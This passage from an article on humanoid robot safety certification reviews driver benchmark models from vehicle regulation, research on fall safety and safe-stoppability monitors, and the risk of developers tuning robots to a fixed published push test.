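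The test then depends on the simulated driver. In *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025) tested the regulation's two driver models on 38 near-crashes recorded in the United States in which another car cut in abruptly. One model does not respond to a car in the next lane until it moves more than 37.5 centimetres from the centre of that lane. The model then takes 1.15 seconds to react, and brakes only if a collision is less than two seconds away. The other uses fuzzy logic to brake more gently or harder depending on the danger.

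| Compared with the real driver | Threshold model | Fuzzy-logic model |
|---|---|---|
| Braked earlier | 7 | 28 |
| Braked later but did not crash | 24 | 10 |
| Braked later and crashed | 3 | 0 |
| Did not brake | 4 | 0 |

Regulators who relied on the threshold model would classify three collisions as unpreventable even though real drivers had avoided them. The sample somewhat favours the human drivers because it contains only near-crashes. This bias is probably small, since only three of the 685 events in the original set were crashes. Olleja and colleagues conclude that the threshold model is not competent enough and that the fuzzy-logic model may be too careful.

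### Does the rule carry over to robots?

The foreseeability criterion applies fairly well to robots, because machinery standards already require manufacturers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse. But the vehicle guidance omits part of what a robot standard would need. According to BSI's *Road vehicles test scenarios for automated driving systems*, ISO 34502, a guide to evaluating automated vehicles with test scenarios, applies only to limited-access highways and does not address misuse. Warehouses have no such limits on who can approach a robot, and somebody may shove a humanoid to see whether it falls.

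Preventability is harder to transfer to legged robots. The simulated driver and the automated system control similar cars, but a person and a humanoid have different bodies, and a four-legged robot has no obvious human equivalent. The Digit comparison with an Olympic boxer's punch doesn't help, because it describes how strong the blow is, not how well a person could withstand it.

Human ability may also be the wrong standard because it doesn't account for the harm a fall can cause. A stumbling person can fall on a bystander too, but a robot's metal body could cause worse injuries, even if robots fell exactly as often as people.

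A better equivalent of the careful driver might be a reference controller running on the same robot body. A fall would count as preventable if the reference controller usually stayed upright after the same push. This would avoid blaming the software for falls that no controller could prevent on that body. However, a manufacturer could then make falls unpreventable by building an unstable robot, so the standard would also need to set a minimum push that every robot must withstand. The reference controller would need an independent check like the one Olleja and colleagues made of the driver models.

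The vehicle rule also limits the duty to avoid a collision to cases where the system can do so safely without causing another, according to the text reproduced by Lexploria, a legal research service. A robot test could follow the same principle by not counting a recovery as a success if the robot steps on somebody or hits them with an arm.

### Testing the fall itself

Once a push is too strong for any controller to withstand, pushing harder gives little new information about balance. It also doesn't make the fall much more violent, because most of the energy comes from gravity. If the centre of mass of the 35-kilogram humanoid drops by 0.6 metres, gravity contributes about 206 joules. A push of 30 N·s adds about 13 joules, and one of 60 N·s adds about 51. Doubling the push therefore raises the total energy by less than a fifth.

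A laboratory can test the fall separately by starting the controller only once the robot is falling. Azulay, Xu and colleagues did this with a real G1 in *Unified Perceptive Fall Safety for Humanoids* (2026). They pushed the robot with its controller off, then turned the controller on when the robot had tilted by 20 degrees. The controller used a depth camera on the robot's head to find surfaces that could support the robot during the fall.

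In simulation, the robot was upright and stable again within 7.5 seconds in 91.3 per cent of falls, compared with 80.6 per cent for a version without the camera. The physical tests had only five trials per setting. Even if all five trials succeed, the true failure rate could be as high as 45 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

The physical tests also show why a recovery rate is not enough. After sideways falls and diagonal falls towards stairs, the version without the camera sometimes got up after an upper-body impact that the experimenters considered unsafe. Azulay and colleagues therefore marked these recoveries separately. A test that only checked whether the robot was standing at the end would have counted them as full successes.

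In their 2025 study of self-protective falling, Shi and colleagues measured the damage directly. They pushed a simulated G1 and also disabled one motor in its left leg while it walked. Switching off all joint torque during the fall gave the worst results for contact force, kinetic energy and joints hitting their limits. Cutting power to a humanoid that is already falling can therefore increase the damage.

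The controller trained for falling braced the robot with its arms and spread its legs, which reduced the forces on the head, torso and pelvis but increased those on the wrists. Spreading the limbs may protect the robot but make it more likely to hit someone nearby. In the physical demonstration, a researcher pushed the robot by hand, so another laboratory could not repeat the same fall.

Neither study measured the force on a person. A certification test for falls would need a standard starting tilt, an instrumented dummy beside the robot, and a limit based on human injury. The fall rate would be a separate result, because a robot that falls gently may still fall too often.

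### Can the robot still be stopped safely?

An emergency stop can come at any moment, including just after a push. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, trained a neural network as a monitor that estimates the probability that the stop controller will bring a humanoid from its current state to a stable standing position without a fall, a collision or a joint exceeding its limits. If the probability is too low, the monitor can trigger a stop before the situation gets worse.

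They recorded a real G1 taking an object from a conveyor cart, carrying it and putting it down. They then recreated moments from these recordings in a simulator and triggered a stop at each one. When they sampled the recordings evenly, about 35 per cent of the simulated stops failed. In this task, failures were typically upper-body collisions while the legs stood still, because the stop controller returned the arms to their default position without any information about what was around them.

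The risk was highest while the robot was picking up or putting down the object, so a test that stopped it only during steady walking would miss most of the problem. This is a strong argument for triggering stops throughout a task.

To save simulation time, Sun and colleagues took more samples from stretches of the task where the monitor made mistakes. They tested the results on five further runs of the real robot.

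| Training samples | Safe states recognised | Unsafe states recognised |
|---|---|---|
| 4,099, focused on mistakes | 70.0% | 94.1% |
| 4,169, spread evenly | 82.2% | 88.7% |
| 6,820, spread evenly | 77.3% | 93.3% |

The focused monitor missed about one unsafe state in 17 and raised a false alarm in 30 per cent of safe ones. Its lead of 0.8 percentage points over the larger evenly sampled set is too small to mean much after five runs. In simulation, a floor with more grip reduced the share of unsafe states that a monitor detected from 88.8 to 74.7 per cent, because the robot could tip over the edge of its foot when it braked hard.

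Sun and colleagues' simulation results do not support their claim that their method can meet safety integrity level 2, a reliability grade roughly equivalent to performance level d. They base the claim on one setting that recognised more than 99 per cent of unsafe states, but the grade limits dangerous failures per hour, which a detection rate does not measure. At that setting, the monitor also rejected 38 per cent of safe states. If someone presses the stop button once in 100 hours, 35 per cent of states are unsafe and the monitor misses 1 per cent of those, 35 stops would fail in a million hours, whereas the grade requires fewer than one. The experiments also included no pushes, so they do not show whether the robot could stop safely after somebody had bumped into it.

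### Training to a published test

Developers can train a controller on the pushes in a published test. Its score may then improve much more than its safety.

The warehouse humanoid shows how large the effect could be. Suppose its developer trains it to withstand hard blows from the left, so that it falls after 2 per cent of them instead of 20 per cent, and nothing else changes. Its chance of passing the fixed test rises from 11 to 82 per cent, but if a quarter of hard bumps in the warehouse come from the left, its overall fall rate drops by only 15 per cent.

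A laboratory could keep the test secret, but manufacturers need to know what a standard requires before they design a robot. A secret test is also hard to check for fairness. Each use of the test would reveal something about the pushes, so the laboratory would have to keep replacing them.

A certifier can avoid most of these problems by publishing the range of pushes and drawing the actual ones at random on the day of the test. If the ten hard blows came from random directions, the specially trained humanoid would pass only 19 per cent of the time. A developer could still train for the whole range, but that would make the robot safer across the whole range. ISO 34502 includes an annex on a related method for vehicles, constrained random testing to find unknown critical scenarios (ISO, 2022).

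Random draws make comparisons less fair, because one robot may get easier pushes than another. The laboratory can avoid this by using the same draw for every robot in a test round and publishing it afterwards. A few fixed pushes are still useful for checking that equipment in different laboratories gives the same results and for comparing a new software version with an old one.

Allowing repeated attempts weakens any of these tests. The original humanoid has an 11 per cent chance of passing the fixed test in one attempt, but a 68 per cent chance of passing at least once in ten. A standard should therefore limit retests and require manufacturers to report every attempt.

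A very severe test could also encourage developers to sacrifice normal performance. In *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning* (2021), Lechner and colleagues argued that training on worst-case inputs caused new kinds of errors in robots. In a 2022 follow-up covering driving, robot navigation and gesture recognition, they found that the loss of normal accuracy still outweighed the gain in robustness by about ten to one.

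In later work on legged robots, occasional attacks during training made both ANYmal and the humanoid in Zhang and colleagues' study more robust with little harm to ordinary walking, although constant attacks made the humanoid overcautious. These results are compatible with those of Lechner and colleagues, who studied different tasks and attacks, but they show that the harm to ordinary performance depends on how frequent and strong the attacks are. A certification test should therefore also measure how well the robot does its ordinary job, so that a manufacturer can't pass with a robot that stays upright mainly by hardly moving.
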